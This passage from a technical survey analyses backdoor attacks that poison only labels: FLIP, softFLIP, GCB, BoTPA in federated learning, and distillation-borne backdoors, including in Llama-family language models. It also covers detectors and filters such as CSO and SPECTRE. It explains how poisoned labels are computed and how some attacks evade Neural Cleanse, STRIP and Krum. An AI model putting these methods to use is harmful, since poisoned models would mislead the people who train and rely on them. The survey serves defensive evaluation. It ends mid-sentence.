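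BARBIE did much worse in an independent test. Yang and colleagues ran its official code on 20 CIFAR-10 models with their Checkerboard backdoor and 200 benign ones. It detected 2% of the backdoored models and flagged 7.3% of the benign ones. The target class had an average score of about 0.51, well within the benign range. Checkerboard uses hard, correct labels and very few poisoned images, so soft labels don't explain this failure, but it shows that a backdoor can work without making its target class dominant in BARBIE's scores.

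None of Zhang and colleagues' attacks trained on triggered images with soft labels, though the adaptive attacks come closest. LSP could be harder for BARBIE to detect, because BARBIE searches for the representation that yields the most confident prediction. That can be the trigger's representation when the label is hard, but with a label of 0.575, the class's clean features would usually yield a more confident prediction, and the search might find those instead. However, BARBIE can also flag an unusually weak representation, so the result is hard to predict without running the test.

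### Removing the features that belong to the class

Many detectors look for a class with an extreme statistic, such as a very small mask, but a class with distinctive features can produce an extreme value without any backdoor. *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (Yang, Miller and Kesidis) addresses this with class subspace orthogonalisation (CSO), which suppresses those features during the search. What remains should be small for a clean class and larger for the target class, where the trigger also contributes.

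The method needs about ten clean images per class. It first learns a mask over the activations of the last convolutional layer, so that the network can recognise the class from the activations the mask keeps but not from the others. It then adds a penalty to the detector's objective: the average cosine similarity between the candidate input's features and the clean images' masked features. Negative similarities count as zero.

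The strongest version builds on MMBD, a detector that searches for an input with the largest possible margin, meaning the logit gap between a class and its closest rival. For a candidate class t, the combined method minimises

$$-\Big[g_t(z) - \max_{k\ne t} g_k(z)\Big] + \lambda\, C_t(z)$$

where g denotes the logits, z is the input and C<sub>t</sub> is the penalty.

Yang, Miller and Kesidis also devised a mixed-label attack that, like TaCT, gives the target label only to triggered images from a source class. The table shows the percentage of 50 runs on ten CIFAR-10 models in which each detector was correct. For backdoored models, a result counted as correct only if the detector also identified the target class.

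| Detector | Clean models | BadNet, target labels only | BadNet, mixed labels | One pixel, target labels only | One pixel, mixed labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 72 | 94 | 48 | 78 | 10 |
| Neural Cleanse with CSO | 70 | 90 | 66 | 96 | 38 |
| MMBD | 86 | 66 | 40 | 68 | 20 |
| MMBD with CSO | 96 | 96 | 70 | 100 | 94 |

Mixed labels made detection harder for every method, and CSO restored much of the lost performance. However, the image's class determines its label in this attack, so the network can assign high confidence in both cases, and the attack doesn't create a low-confidence backdoor. The random split in Adaptive-Blend is a closer test of such a backdoor, and MMBD with CSO did well there too. It also found the correct target in at least 90% of runs when the trigger was a piece of a dog's face and the target class was "dog". This design was meant to make the trigger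 resemble the features that CSO suppresses.

No experiment in the main comparison used soft labels. An LSP label with a = 3.5 sets a target margin of 2.5 on triggered images. A clean image that a ten-class model recognises with 99% confidence has a margin of at least 6.8 if the remaining probability is spread evenly over the other classes. Plain MMBD could therefore find a larger margin from ordinary class features than from the trigger. CSO penalises those features, so a margin of 2.5 might be enough to stand out if the margins for the other classes are well below it.

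## Optimised labels on untouched images: FLIP and softFLIP

Unlike the attacks described so far, those of Jha and colleagues change only the labels. FLIP (Flipping Labels to Inject Poison) gives a small share of clean training images the wrong labels, while softFLIP replaces the labels with probability vectors and targets knowledge distillation. In both attacks, the trigger first appears when the attacker uses it on the trained model.

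### From a backdoored model to a set of labels

Ideally, the attacker would search for the labels that give the trained network the highest attack success rate and clean accuracy. This is computationally out of reach, because improving the labels would mean differentiating through the victim's entire training run. FLIP instead trains networks that have the backdoor and looks for labels that push another network along the same path. The technique, trajectory matching, comes from research on compressing large training sets into small ones. It has three steps:

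1. Train "expert" models on conventionally poisoned data and save their parameters at regular intervals. In the main experiment, the experts saw all 50,000 CIFAR-10 images plus a triggered copy of each of the 5,000 trucks, labeled "deer".
2. Start from a saved set of parameters and take one gradient step on the batch the expert used. From the same starting point, take another step on the same batch with the triggers removed and adjustable soft labels in place of the original ones. Change the labels so that the two steps end closer together, and repeat this for many saved points.
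3. Score each image by its largest wrong-class logit minus its true-class logit. Relabel the m images with the highest scores, giving each its highest-scoring wrong class.

The loss in the second step is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{param}} = \frac{\|\theta_{k+1}-\phi_{k+1}\|^2}{\|\theta_{k+1}-\theta_k\|^2}$$

where θ<sub>k</sub> is the starting point, θ<sub>k+1</sub> is where the expert's batch leads, and φ<sub>k+1</sub> is where the clean images with the new labels lead. The loss is 0 if the two steps match and 1 if the second step goes nowhere. Dividing by the length of the expert's step keeps the large steps of early training from dominating. If the loss were zero at every step, training on clean images would reproduce the expert exactly. The real match is imperfect, so the victim's network drifts away from the expert's path.

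### Why labels can stand in for a trigger

Both steps start from the same parameters, so with plain gradient descent the loss compares two gradients. An image x with label q contributes

$$g = J(x)^{\top}(p-q)$$

where p is the model's output and J(x) records how each parameter affects each logit. The image fixes J(x), but the attacker controls q and can therefore decide how much each image pushes the parameters in each of its available directions.

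A small invented example shows how this can imitate a trigger. In the last layer, an image with features h changes the weight vector for "deer" in proportion to (q − p)h, where q and p are now the probabilities of that class alone. Suppose the trigger moves a truck's features from h<sub>0</sub> to h<sub>0</sub> + d, with d at right angles to h<sub>0</sub>. Clean trucks also vary a little along d. Take one at h<sub>0</sub> + 0.2d and another at h<sub>0</sub> − 0.2d, and let the model give every truck a deer probability of 0.1. If the attacker sets the first truck's deer label to 0.6 and the second's to 0, together they contribute

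$$0.5\,(h_0+0.2d)-0.1\,(h_0-0.2d) = 0.4h_0+0.12d$$

Four average trucks with their true labels contribute −0.4h<sub>0</sub>, which leaves an update of 0.12d. It raises the deer score of trucks with the trigger but not of the average truck, although no training image contained the trigger.

The method depends on natural images varying in the right directions, because labels alone can't produce an arbitrary gradient. With ten classes, each label has nine degrees of freedom, so the labels in a batch of 256 images can change the gradient in at most 2,304 independent directions. The ResNet-32 in the main experiment has about 500,000 parameters, and its gradient has one dimension for each.

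FLIP seems to pick images that resemble the trigger in the features a network learns. Jha and colleagues tested whether a simpler similarity was enough by relabeling the images with the largest inner product with the trigger pattern. With 1,500 flips, the attack success rate was 32.0%, compared with 23.0% for randomly chosen trucks and 99.8% for FLIP. When the experts had only random weights, FLIP reached 22.4%, no better than random selection, but after a single epoch of expert training it reached 86.8%.

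Jha and colleagues also tracked the gradient's direction. At first, the gradient from their labels pointed the same way as the gradient from clean data with true labels. After about 200 batches, a little less than one epoch, it switched abruptly to the direction of the expert's gradient, and the matching loss fell at the same time.

### How many flips the attack needs

The table gives attack success rates in percent for a ResNet-32 on CIFAR-10, where the attacker wants trucks with the trigger to be classified as deer. The pixel trigger changes three pixels, the sinusoidal trigger adds a faint wave to the whole image, and the patch trigger puts a small black-and-white pattern in each corner. The last column gives the clean accuracy for the sinusoidal trigger, which was 92.38% without flips.

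| Flips | As a share of the 5,000 trucks | Random trucks labeled "deer" | FLIP, pixel | FLIP, sinusoidal | FLIP, patch | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 3 | not reported | 3.3 | 12.4 | 28.4 | 92.26 |
| 300 | 6 | not reported | 6.0 | 54.9 | 95.3 | 92.09 |
| 500 | 10 | 7.7 | 10.8 | 87.2 | 99.6 | 91.73 |
| 1,000 | 20 | 16.2 | 21.2 | 99.4 | 99.5 | 90.68 |
| 1,500 | 30 | 23.0 | 29.9 | 99.8 | 99.9 | 89.87 |

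A label-only attack can have a high success rate without a working backdoor. If 30% of trucks are labelled "deer", a network may call a similar share of test trucks deer whether or not they carry a trigger. The success rate of random relabelling follows the second column closely. With 5,000 flips, when every truck was labelled "deer", the success rate reached 94.9%, but clean accuracy fell to 83.0% because the network no longer recognised trucks.

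The results for the pixel trigger follow the second column almost exactly, so they are no evidence that the network learned the trigger. With the sinusoidal trigger, most of the 99.8% success rate at 1,500 flips must depend on the trigger itself, because clean accuracy fell by 2.5 points, or about 250 of the 10,000 test images. Even if all of these were trucks newly misclassified as deer, they would account for only a quarter of the 1,000 test trucks. The attack also worked when the trigger had to turn images from all nine other classes into deer, with a success rate of 95.6% at 1,500 flips.

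FLIP's flips don't have to involve the source or target class, but most did in the truck-to-deer attack that Dey and Islam (2026) examined in *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*. Of the 1,500 flips, 1,297 were on trucks and 1,209 changed the label to "deer". Dey and Islam reproduced the sinusoidal result, at 99.73%, but reached only 32.4% with the patch trigger, about what plain relabeling would give.

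### Other networks and partial knowledge

An attacker who supplies labels may not know which network the victim will train, so Jha and colleagues optimised labels with one architecture and trained a different one on them. The architectures included VGG-19, an older and much larger convolutional network, and a vision transformer already trained on ImageNet. The victim retrained only the transformer's last layer.

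| Experts | Victim | Success at 500 flips (%) | Success at 1,500 flips (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-32 | ResNet-32 | 87.2 | 99.8 |
| ResNet-18 | ResNet-32 | 74.5 | 95.2 |
| ResNet-32 | ResNet-18 | 60.0 | 98.0 |
| ResNet-18 | ResNet-18 | 49.0 | 82.4 |
| ResNet-32 | VGG-19 | 23.1 | 63.0 |
| VGG-19 | VGG-19 | 21.4 | 69.5 |
| ResNet-32 | Vision transformer | 14.5 | 40.2 |
| VGG-19 | Vision transformer | 16.7 | 30.7 |

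The choice of victim network mattered more than whether it matched the experts. Against a ResNet-18, labels from ResNet-32 experts worked better than labels from ResNet-18 experts. The vision transformer was the hardest to attack, and the 30.7% reached against it with VGG-19 experts is again close to what relabeled trucks alone could produce.

Knowledge of the training images was more important. When Jha and colleagues optimised labels with access to only 20% of the images, 1,500 flips gave a success rate of 21.8%. The rate rose to 74.1% with access to 40% of the images and 98.5% with access to 80%. A single crowd worker who sees a small part of a dataset is therefore a much weaker attacker than a labelling company that sees all of it. Jha and colleagues estimate that computing the labels for a minimal attack takes just under an hour on one graphics processor.

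### Flipped images drift towards the target class

Jha and colleagues plotted the victim network's latent features along the two directions of greatest variation. During training, the images with flipped labels began to merge with the target class. This weakens the latent separability that filters such as spectral signatures rely on.

Any network that memorises random labelling mistakes would show the same drift. The victim's networks reached nearly 100% accuracy on their training labels, so they had to place most flipped trucks on the deer side of the decision boundary. The plot also shows only two dimensions, and groups that overlap there can be separate in the full feature space. SPECTRE still found enough of the flipped images to stop the attack.

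By Dey and Islam's count, flipped images make up about 19% of the images labeled "deer", if few real deer lost their label. That is too many for rarity to explain why a filter would miss them. A filter that misses them must be failing because their features are too close to those of real deer, or because the class varies more in other directions.

### Choosing the trigger as well as the labels

FLIP takes the trigger as given and searches for labels that suit it. *Breaking the Stealth-Potency Trade-off in Clean-Image Backdoors with Generative Trigger Optimization* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, AAAI 2026) presents GCB, an attack that searches for the trigger too. GCB looks for a visual property, such as background colour, that some training images already have, that a network can easily recognise, and that has little to do with the image's class.

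A generative network learns to add the property to an image, while a second network learns to recognise it. The attacker assigns the target class to the training images that show the property most strongly. These images act much like ordinary poisoned samples, except that the trigger was already in them. To attack the trained model, the attacker uses the generative network to add the property to a new image.

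With 0.5% of the labels changed, the average success rate over six image sets was 92.1%, and clean accuracy fell by 0.6 points. On CIFAR-10 with 1% of the labels changed, GCB reached 100%. FLIP reached 58.1% at the same poisoning rate in Jha and colleagues' test with all source classes, though on a different network. FLIP's advantage is that the attacker can choose a simple trigger in advance, such as a patch, while a GCB attacker has to use whatever property the search finds and run every test image through a generative network.

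Xu and colleagues also explain why changing labels lowers accuracy. If the relabeled training images share some feature, a similar proportion of clean test images will have it too, and the network will misclassify those. FLIP's results roughly fit this explanation, since changing 2% of the labels lowered clean accuracy by 1.7 points and changing 3% lowered it by 2.5. The same effect applies to GCB, but GCB needs fewer flips.

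FLIP did worse in Xu and colleagues' tests than Jha and colleagues reported. It succeeded only on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, with accuracy losses above five points, and Xu and colleagues describe it as highly sensitive to the victim's architecture. In Jha and colleagues' test with all source classes, FLIP reached a success rate of 95.6% and lowered accuracy by only 2.2 points. The two groups' different networks may explain part of the disagreement. The earlier transfer results suggest that some networks resist FLIP even when the experts have the same architecture. Another label-only method, *Clean-image Backdoor Attacks* (2024), had a success rate below 50% on CIFAR-10 in Xu and colleagues' tests.

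GCB also shows that an attacker can evade STRIP and Neural Cleanse without spreading labels over several classes. All its false labels are hard labels for the same target class, yet triggered and clean inputs had similar entropies under STRIP, and the Neural Cleanse scores stayed below 2. Xu and colleagues attribute the STRIP result to their trigger, a natural feature that varies in strength. They think Neural Cleanse fails because it searches for a fixed patch, while their trigger changes the whole image in a different way each time.

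### softFLIP: keeping the vectors

Researchers had considered knowledge distillation on clean images a defence against backdoors, and Jha and colleagues confirmed that it stops an ordinary backdoor. Their backdoored teacher misclassified 99.8% of triggered images, but the student trained on its outputs for clean images misclassified only 0.2%, because those outputs contain almost no information about the trigger.

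softFLIP uses the vectors from FLIP's second step directly, without rounding them to hard labels. To limit the damage to clean accuracy, the attacker mixes each optimised vector q* with the true label y:

$$\tilde{q} = \alpha\, y + (1-\alpha)\, q^{*}$$

At α = 1 all labels are true, and at α = 0 the attack is at full strength. Each cell below gives clean accuracy, then attack success, in percent. With true labels, clean accuracy was about 92.4% for the ResNet-32 and 94.1% for the ResNet-18. For the last column, Jha and colleagues rounded the mixed labels to hard ones.

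| α | ResNet-32, sinusoidal | ResNet-32, patch | ResNet-18, sinusoidal | ResNet-18, sinusoidal, rounded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90.04 / 100 | 88.05 / 100 | 92.97 / 98.7 | 92.59 / 95.2 |
| 0.4 | 90.11 / 100 | 88.44 / 100 | 93.13 / 96.0 | 92.87 / 89.7 |
| 0.6 | 90.45 / 99.9 | 88.99 / 100 | 93.25 / 95.6 | 93.25 / 90.0 |
| 0.8 | 91.02 / 99.0 | 89.86 / 100 | 93.67 / 86.1 | 93.56 / 57.3 |
| 0.9 | 91.95 / 25.3 | 90.85 / 100 | 93.91 / 33.6 | 94.12 / 3.9 |

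Mixing in more of the true label makes the attack less noticeable and, with the sinusoidal trigger, less effective. Most of the drop came between α = 0.8 and α = 0.9, where the success rate on the ResNet-32 fell from 99.0% to 25.3%. The patch trigger still worked every time at α = 0.9. Keeping the label vectors rather than rounding them helped the attacker most on the ResNet-18. On the ResNet-32, rounding made little difference for the sinusoidal trigger, and at α = 0.9 the rounded labels had a slightly higher success rate, 29.2%.

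The rounded results don't fit the mixing formula. When α is above 0.5, the true class always has the largest probability, so rounding to the largest entry would restore every true label and remove the attack. Yet the attack still reached 57.3% with rounded labels at α = 0.8. The appendix describes mixing the true labels with averaged logits instead of probabilities, which could leave a wrong class with the largest value. The results therefore don't establish that the attack works when every label gives the true class a probability of at least 80%.

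The experiments also don't include a malicious teacher model. Jha and colleagues computed one vector per training image and trained the students on those vectors. A company that returns predictions over the internet could do the same if it already had the student's images. If it handed over a model's weights instead, the model itself would have to produce the optimised vectors, and Jha and colleagues didn't train such a model.

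### Backdoors that survive distillation

Other researchers start with a backdoored teacher and look for triggers that students can learn from its ordinary outputs. *Clean Data Can Still Carry Backdoors* (2026) argues that distillation erases artificial triggers because clean images don't contain them, so it searches for patterns that clean images do contain. *BackWeak* (2025) fine-tunes the teacher with a weak trigger so that students inherit the backdoor. Ma's attack in *How to Backdoor Image Knowledge Distillation* (2025) uses a clean teacher instead. The attacker adds triggered images to the distillation data after altering them so that the teacher assigns them to the target class.

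Language models show a similar pattern. In *Pay Attention to the Triggers*, De Muri, Vero and colleagues (2025) distilled six backdoored versions of Llama 2 by training students on the teachers' logits for clean instructions. No student's backdoor fired more than 5.7% of the time, even though one teacher's fired 93.3% of the time. The triggers were strings that hardly ever appeared in the instructions. When the researchers built triggers from several common words instead, attacks on the students succeeded up to about 60% of the time. Each word appeared often and shifted the teacher's logits slightly towards the attacker's behaviour, although the full combination was rare.

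Rare strings can also work as triggers if the distillation prompts contain them. Fu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *On-policy distillation as a Backdoor Propagation Channel*, put the trigger in 2% of the prompts. In on-policy distillation, the student writes its own answers and the teacher supplies probabilities for each next word. The trigger worked 89.2% of the time with this method, compared with 61.7% for conventional distillation on the teacher's probabilities and 56.7% for training on the teacher's text alone. The gap between the last two is smaller than the variation between runs, so it doesn't show that the probabilities add much in conventional distillation.

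In all three language-model studies, including the one by Sumit and colleagues described below, the attacker backdoors the teacher by fine-tuning it, and the student learns from the teacher's actual outputs. None of them tests an attacker setting the probabilities directly, as in softFLIP, and there seems to be no published test of this. Fu and colleagues did edit the teacher's probabilities, but as a diagnostic and a defence. When they removed the difference between the teacher's predictions for triggered and clean versions of a prompt, the difference in the student's behaviour almost disappeared. On-policy distillation can therefore pass on a backdoor through probabilities, which makes an attack like softFLIP plausible for language models, but the result doesn't show how an attacker would find suitable probabilities for prompts without the trigger.

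A student's backdoor may also come from the poisoned prompts and answers rather than from the teacher's probabilities. *Inherited or Learned?* (Sumit, Rahman et al., 2026) trained students on 3,000 prompts, 150 of which ended with a rare string meant to trigger a refusal. Some students had no teacher and learned from human-written answers, except that the answer to each triggered prompt was a refusal. Llama and Gemma students trained this way refused 87% to 93% of triggered prompts. The smaller Qwen student refused about 10% without a teacher, 62% when trained on the teacher's text, and 95% when trained on the teacher's text and probabilities.

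## Soft labels for intermediate classes in federated learning

In federated learning, many clients, such as phones or hospitals, train copies of a shared model on their own data. A server combines the resulting changes to the weights, called updates, into a new shared model and sends it back for the next round. The server never sees the clients' data, but it can reject updates that are statistical outliers or limit any one client's influence when it combines the updates.

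*Partner in Crime* (Sun, Sugrim and colleagues, 2024) uses soft labels in federated learning. Its method, BoTPA, strengthens attacks that make the shared model classify images from a source class as a target class. It does this by also changing the labels of "intermediate" classes, which the network treats as similar to the source class.

### Misdirecting a class without a trigger

None of the attacks that BoTPA strengthens uses a trigger:

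- Label flipping, which Tolpegin, Truex and colleagues (2020) studied in *Data Poisoning Attacks Against Federated Learning Systems*, relabels the source images on malicious clients as the target class. The clients then train normally.
- Explicit boosting, from Bhagoji, Chakraborty and colleagues (2019), *Analyzing Federated Learning through an Adversarial Lens*, also multiplies the malicious update so that averaging doesn't drown it out.
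- Stealthy model poisoning, from the same paper, adds two terms to the malicious client's loss. One keeps the model accurate on correctly labeled data, and the other keeps the update close to those of honest clients.

These attacks are not backdoors. If the source class is "dog" and the target is "cat", the model mistakes ordinary dogs for cats, and anyone who tests it on clean images of dogs can notice. In one of Tolpegin and colleagues' experiments on CIFAR-10, with 30% of clients malicious, label flipping reduced the share of source images classified correctly to 19.7%. Sun and colleagues explicitly exclude triggers because their method changes the labels, not the images. They define the attack success rate as the share of source-class test images that the model assigns to the target class.

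### Choosing the classes and their labels

Label flipping works best between classes that already lie close together in latent features, and *A Survey on Vulnerability of Federated Learning* (2023) describes an attack that picks its target class for this reason. BoTPA allows any target and looks for other classes that can help:

1. The attacker relabels the malicious clients' source images as the target class and trains a surrogate model on these clients' combined data.
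2. Partway through this training, the attacker compares the loss gradients of source images with those of images from every other class except the target. The classes with the highest average cosine similarity (1 for gradients in the same direction, 0 for gradients at right angles) become the intermediate classes.
3. Once the surrogate has converged, the attacker measures how similar its logits for each intermediate class are to its logits for the source class. The average cosine similarity, λ, determines the soft label.
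4. The malicious clients give this label to their images of the intermediate class and carry out the original attack.

If e<sub>t</sub> is the hard label for the target class and e<sub>z</sub> the one for the intermediate class, the new label is

$$q = \lambda\, e_t + (1-\lambda)\, e_z$$

When λ is negative, the images keep their hard label. If horses are an intermediate class in the attack on dogs and λ = 0.3, horse images are labeled 0.7 "horse" and 0.3 "cat".

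The soft label is meant to assign to the target class the part of an intermediate class that resembles the source. But the surrogate has already learned to classify source images as the target class, so λ also reflects how much the intermediate class resembles the target. The formula also allows λ to exceed 0.5, in which case the target class has the largest entry and the label gives a horse image a higher probability of being a cat than a horse.

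### How a label on horses affects dogs

In the last layer, changing the horse label from hard to soft adds a multiple of the horse's features to the weights for "cat" and subtracts the same amount from the weights for "horse". A dog image that shares features with horses then gets a higher cat logit, while its dog logit stays the same. This moves the boundary between dogs and cats towards the dogs, although the label change involves no dog images.

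Sun and colleagues derive the effect of one gradient step. Write f<sub>c</sub>(x) for the probability that the model gives to class c, η for the learning rate, and P<sub>s</sub> and P<sub>z</sub> for the shares of the source and intermediate classes in the client's data. Flipping the source labels changes the client's weights by

$$\Delta_{\text{flip}} = \eta\, P_s\, \mathbb{E}_{x\in s}\big[\nabla\log f_t(x)-\nabla\log f_s(x)\big]$$

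and the soft labels change them further by

$$\Delta_{\text{soft}} = \lambda\,\eta\, P_z\, \mathbb{E}_{x\in z}\big[\nabla\log f_t(x)-\nabla\log f_z(x)\big]$$

They argue that these changes point in nearly the same direction because the attacker chose an intermediate class with similar gradients. That can't be true in the last layer, where both changes raise the target class's weights, but the first lowers the source class's weights and the second lowers the intermediate class's. Even if the two classes had identical features, the cosine similarity would be only 0.5, an angle of 60 degrees. The directions can be closer in the earlier layers if the last layer's weight vectors for the source and intermediate classes are similar.

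Plots of latent features on Fashion-MNIST fit the general idea. With BoTPA, the source and target classes were closer together in the shared model, and each formed a tighter cluster.

### Gains with ordinary averaging

Sun and colleagues simulated 20 clients for Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, and 10 for CH-MNIST, a set of colorectal cancer tissue images in eight classes. The table gives attack success rates in percent, first for label flipping alone and then with BoTPA, when the server simply averages the updates. Each cell is for the pair of source and target classes with the median relative gain, so the pair can differ between cells.

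| Image set | 5% of clients malicious | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 10.2 / 11.9 | 11.7 / 14.7 | 22.3 / 27.3 | 32.4 / 40.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | 13.2 / 15.2 | 14.4 / 17.4 | 19.4 / 27.5 | 31.4 / 43.1 |
| CH-MNIST | not tested | 17.1 / 20.0 | 12.8 / 15.8 | 20.0 / 26.6 |

The gains range from 1.7 to 11.7 percentage points, or from about 15% to 42% of the original rate. (Sun and colleagues give the highest median gain as 36.9% in their abstract but 41.8% in their results.) The largest relative gain for any pair was on CH-MNIST with 30% of clients malicious, where the success rate rose from 12.6% to 30.9%. That pair was the best of 56 possible, so the result is a favourable case.

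These rates include ordinary mistakes, because even a network trained without malicious clients confuses some shirts with T-shirts. Part of the success rate with a single malicious client may therefore not come from the attack.

Overall accuracy hardly changed when BoTPA was added, but this is a weak test of stealth because the source class makes up only a tenth of the test images in Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. If an extra 11.7% of source images went to the target class and the other classes were unaffected, overall accuracy would fall by at most 1.2 points. A server that checked each class separately would have a better chance of detecting the attack.

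BoTPA also worked when clients had uneven shares of each class, with relative gains of up to 38.7%, and when the surrogate had a different architecture from the shared model.

### Results against robust aggregation

Robust aggregation rules replace the plain average with a calculation that a few malicious updates should influence less. Sun and colleagues tested four of these rules on two pairs of classes per image set, such as dog to cat and bird to deer on CIFAR-10. The original attack was always stealthy model poisoning, and the last column shows how much BoTPA raised the attack success rate relative to that attack alone.

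| Rule | How it combines updates | Malicious clients | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | Keeps the one update closest to the others | One client | 13.3% to 94.7%, both Krum rules together |
| Multi-Krum | Keeps several updates chosen in the same way | 10% to 30% | As above |
| Median | Takes the median change for each weight | 5% to 30% | 2.6% to 49.2% |
| Flame | Removes deviating updates, shrinks large ones and adds noise | 5% to 30% | 2.9% to 63.5% |

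Under Krum and Multi-Krum, the success rates with BoTPA came close to 100%. The improvement was large, since a relative gain of 94.7% means that the original attack succeeded at most 51% of the time in that case. But Bhagoji and colleagues had already reported that rules of this kind were not robust to the original attack, so BoTPA's success in evading them is not evidence that soft labels help with evasion.

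The near-perfect rates are probably due in large part to Krum's design. The stealth term draws the malicious update towards the honest ones, which makes Krum more likely to select it. Krum then discards every other update, so no honest update dilutes the attack. Multi-Krum had a similar weakness in these tests because it kept only as many updates as there were malicious clients. With six malicious clients out of 20, all six updates it kept could be malicious. If it had kept ten, at least four would have been honest.

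Median aggregation prevents one client from controlling a whole round, but it allows a small shift in every round. If six of 20 clients push a weight in the same direction, beyond all the honest values, the median lands near the 71st percentile of the honest updates. For normally distributed updates, that is a shift of about 0.57 standard deviations. Pushing harder doesn't shift that weight any further, although soft labels could still help the attacker by pushing additional weights.

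For tumour to mucosa on CH-MNIST, the gain from BoTPA under Median and Flame shrank as the number of malicious clients rose. Sun and colleagues attribute this partly to the higher success rate that more malicious clients achieve without BoTPA, and partly to the altered labels, which make the updates easier to detect when many clients use them.

### Why a comparison of whole updates can miss the attack

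Sun and colleagues argue that soft labels are harder to detect because a soft label can take many more values than a hard label. This matters little in federated learning, since the server receives no labels. Soft labels help conceal the attack there only if they make the model updates look more normal.

Even hard flipped labels can be difficult to detect from a client's whole update. Jebreel, Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues (2022), in *Defending against the Label-flipping Attack in Federated Learning*, point out that malicious and honest clients disagree only about how to label source-class images. This disagreement mainly affects the output-layer weights for the source and target classes. Early layers extract features that many classes share, and large networks have many redundant weights, so the attack has less effect on the whole update as the network gets bigger.

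A ResNet-18 with ten classes has 11.2 million weights, of which only 1,026 belong to the source and target outputs. Suppose honest updates vary independently and equally in every weight, and the attack shifts each of those 1,026 weights by five standard deviations. A defender who examined only these weights would notice the attack immediately, but across all weights, the squared distance between a malicious and an honest update would be only 0.1% larger than between two honest ones. Differences in the clients' data can easily cause more variation than that.

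BoTPA spreads the attack over more outputs. With four intermediate classes on CIFAR-10, it directly affects six of the ten outputs, which are still a tiny part of the network. The soft labels keep the disagreement on each intermediate image small, but they also give a defender more places to look for the attack.

Two defences that predate BoTPA examine the output layer. Jebreel and colleagues extract the gradients for the likely source and target classes, cluster the clients by these gradients and remove the suspicious cluster. *FL-Defender* (Jebreel and Domingo-Ferrer, 2022) compares the angles between clients' last-layer gradients and reduces the weight of clients far from the centre. BoTPA still flips the source labels, so the evidence these methods use should remain in the updates, though its additional changes might obscure or strengthen that evidence.

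Adding a trigger to BoTPA could change how it behaves. Jebreel and Domingo-Ferrer expect backdoors to be stealthier than label flipping, even in the last layer, because a backdoor attacker also trains on clean source images with their true labels. Part of the malicious update is then similar to the honest updates.

### Are the soft labels responsible?

BoTPA changes far more labels than the attack it strengthens. Sun and colleagues chose two intermediate classes for Fashion-MNIST, four for CIFAR-10 and three for CH-MNIST. On CIFAR-10, a malicious client can alter 50% of its labels, up from 10% without BoTPA. When 30% of clients are malicious, the system-wide poisoning rate rises from 3% to as much as 15%.

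An ablation shows that BoTPA's success depends on which classes receive soft labels, not only on how many labels are altered. Sun and colleagues gave soft labels to an equal number of images drawn at random from the classes other than source and target. This worked less well than BoTPA, and for the dog-to-cat attack on CIFAR-10 it worked worse than plain label flipping.

Both sides of that comparison used soft labels, so it can't show whether the soft labels themselves matter. An attacker could instead give the hard target label to a random share λ of the intermediate images and leave the rest unchanged. The average gradient would be the same, with more noise. Giving all the intermediate images the target label would push the model harder in the same direction, since λ only scales Δ<sub>soft</sub>. Sun and colleagues prefer soft labels because they expect less damage to the intermediate classes.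 That is plausible, but testing it would require comparing soft labels with both hard-label versions and separately measuring attack success, accuracy on the intermediate classes and distance from the honest updates.

### Defences proposed since

As a defence, Sun and colleagues suggest that the server run the same images through each client's model and compare how densely the logits of each class cluster. They tried this on two malicious and two honest models, with coats misdirected to "shirt" on Fashion-MNIST. The logits for an intermediate class formed dense, separate groups, while those for an unaffected class were indistinguishable between the two kinds of model. Label smoothing also produces tight clusters in ordinary training, so the soft labels may themselves create a visible trace. Sun and colleagues present the test as an illustration and give no detection or false alarm rates.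 The server would also need suitable images, which it may not have when the data stay with the clients.

There seems to be no published test of a later defence against BoTPA. The newer methods mostly target simpler label changes:

- Rahman, Hasan and colleagues (2025), in *AntiFLipper*, tested label flipping on MNIST and CIFAR-10, including attacks that change over time. Their method matched the accuracy of other defences with much less computation on the server.
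- *FedLAD* (2025) covers label flipping by 20% to 80% of ten clients and compares its method with Krum, Median and three other defences.
- *FLAegis* (2025) covers label flipping and several attacks that manipulate the updates directly.
- *FedNIA* (2025) reports good results against targeted label flipping and backdoors.

A defence that catches plain label flipping has a reasonable chance against BoTPA, because every malicious client still flips its source labels. BoTPA is harder to catch when combined with stealthy model poisoning, where the client also optimises its update to resemble the honest ones. Success against plain label flipping is weak evidence that a defence will catch this combination.

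## Auditing labels with features that never saw them

In federated learning, the server has to infer false labels from model updates. A company that holds its own training set can instead compare each label with its image. FLIP changes only the labels, so there is nothing else in the data to check. Most filters that search a training set use the latent features of a network trained on the suspect data, and that network has already fitted the false labels. To test how much this matters, Dey and Islam kept the detection method fixed, changed only the features it used, and retrained the victim's network on the images that remained after filtering.

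### How the usual filters did against FLIP

Jha and colleagues had already tried three filters on their own attack. The table gives the attack's success rates, in percent, on a ResNet-32 retrained on CIFAR-10 after filtering. The source class is trucks and the target class is deer.

| Filter | Sinusoidal, 500 flips | Sinusoidal, 1,500 flips | Patch, 500 flips | Patch, 1,500 flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
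| None | 87.2 | 99.8 | 99.6 | 99.9 |
| Activation clustering | 84.8 | 86.3 | 95.9 | 96.4 |
| Spectral signatures | 85.3 | 79.4 | 96.8 | 98.3 |
| SPECTRE | 0.2 | 1.7 | 0.3 | 3.4 |

SPECTRE stopped FLIP every time, so a defence against the attack existed from the start. Jha and colleagues recommend SPECTRE to practitioners but did not report how many clean images it deleted.

### SPECTRE: rescaling the features first

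Spectral signatures rank the samples of a class along the direction in which the class varies most. That direction may have nothing to do with the poison. Hayase, Kong and colleagues (2021), in *SPECTRE*, correct for this in four steps:

1. Project the features of the class onto the k directions of greatest variation.
2. Estimate the mean and covariance of the clean samples with a robust method, which a small share of outliers cannot distort much.
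3. Whiten the features, meaning rescale them so that the clean samples have a variance of about 1 in every direction.
4. Score each sample and delete the highest scores, 1.5 times as many as the assumed number of poisoned samples.

Suppose the clean features have a standard deviation of 10 in one direction and 1 in another, and 5% of the class is poison that lies 5 units away in the second direction. The poison raises the variance in the second direction from 1 to 2.19, which is still far below the 100 in the first, so spectral signatures would score examples along the first direction and miss the poison. After whitening with the clean covariance, the variances are 1 and 2.19, so the top direction is the one that separates the poison.

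The score in step 4 combines all the directions but gives more weight to those with excess variance:

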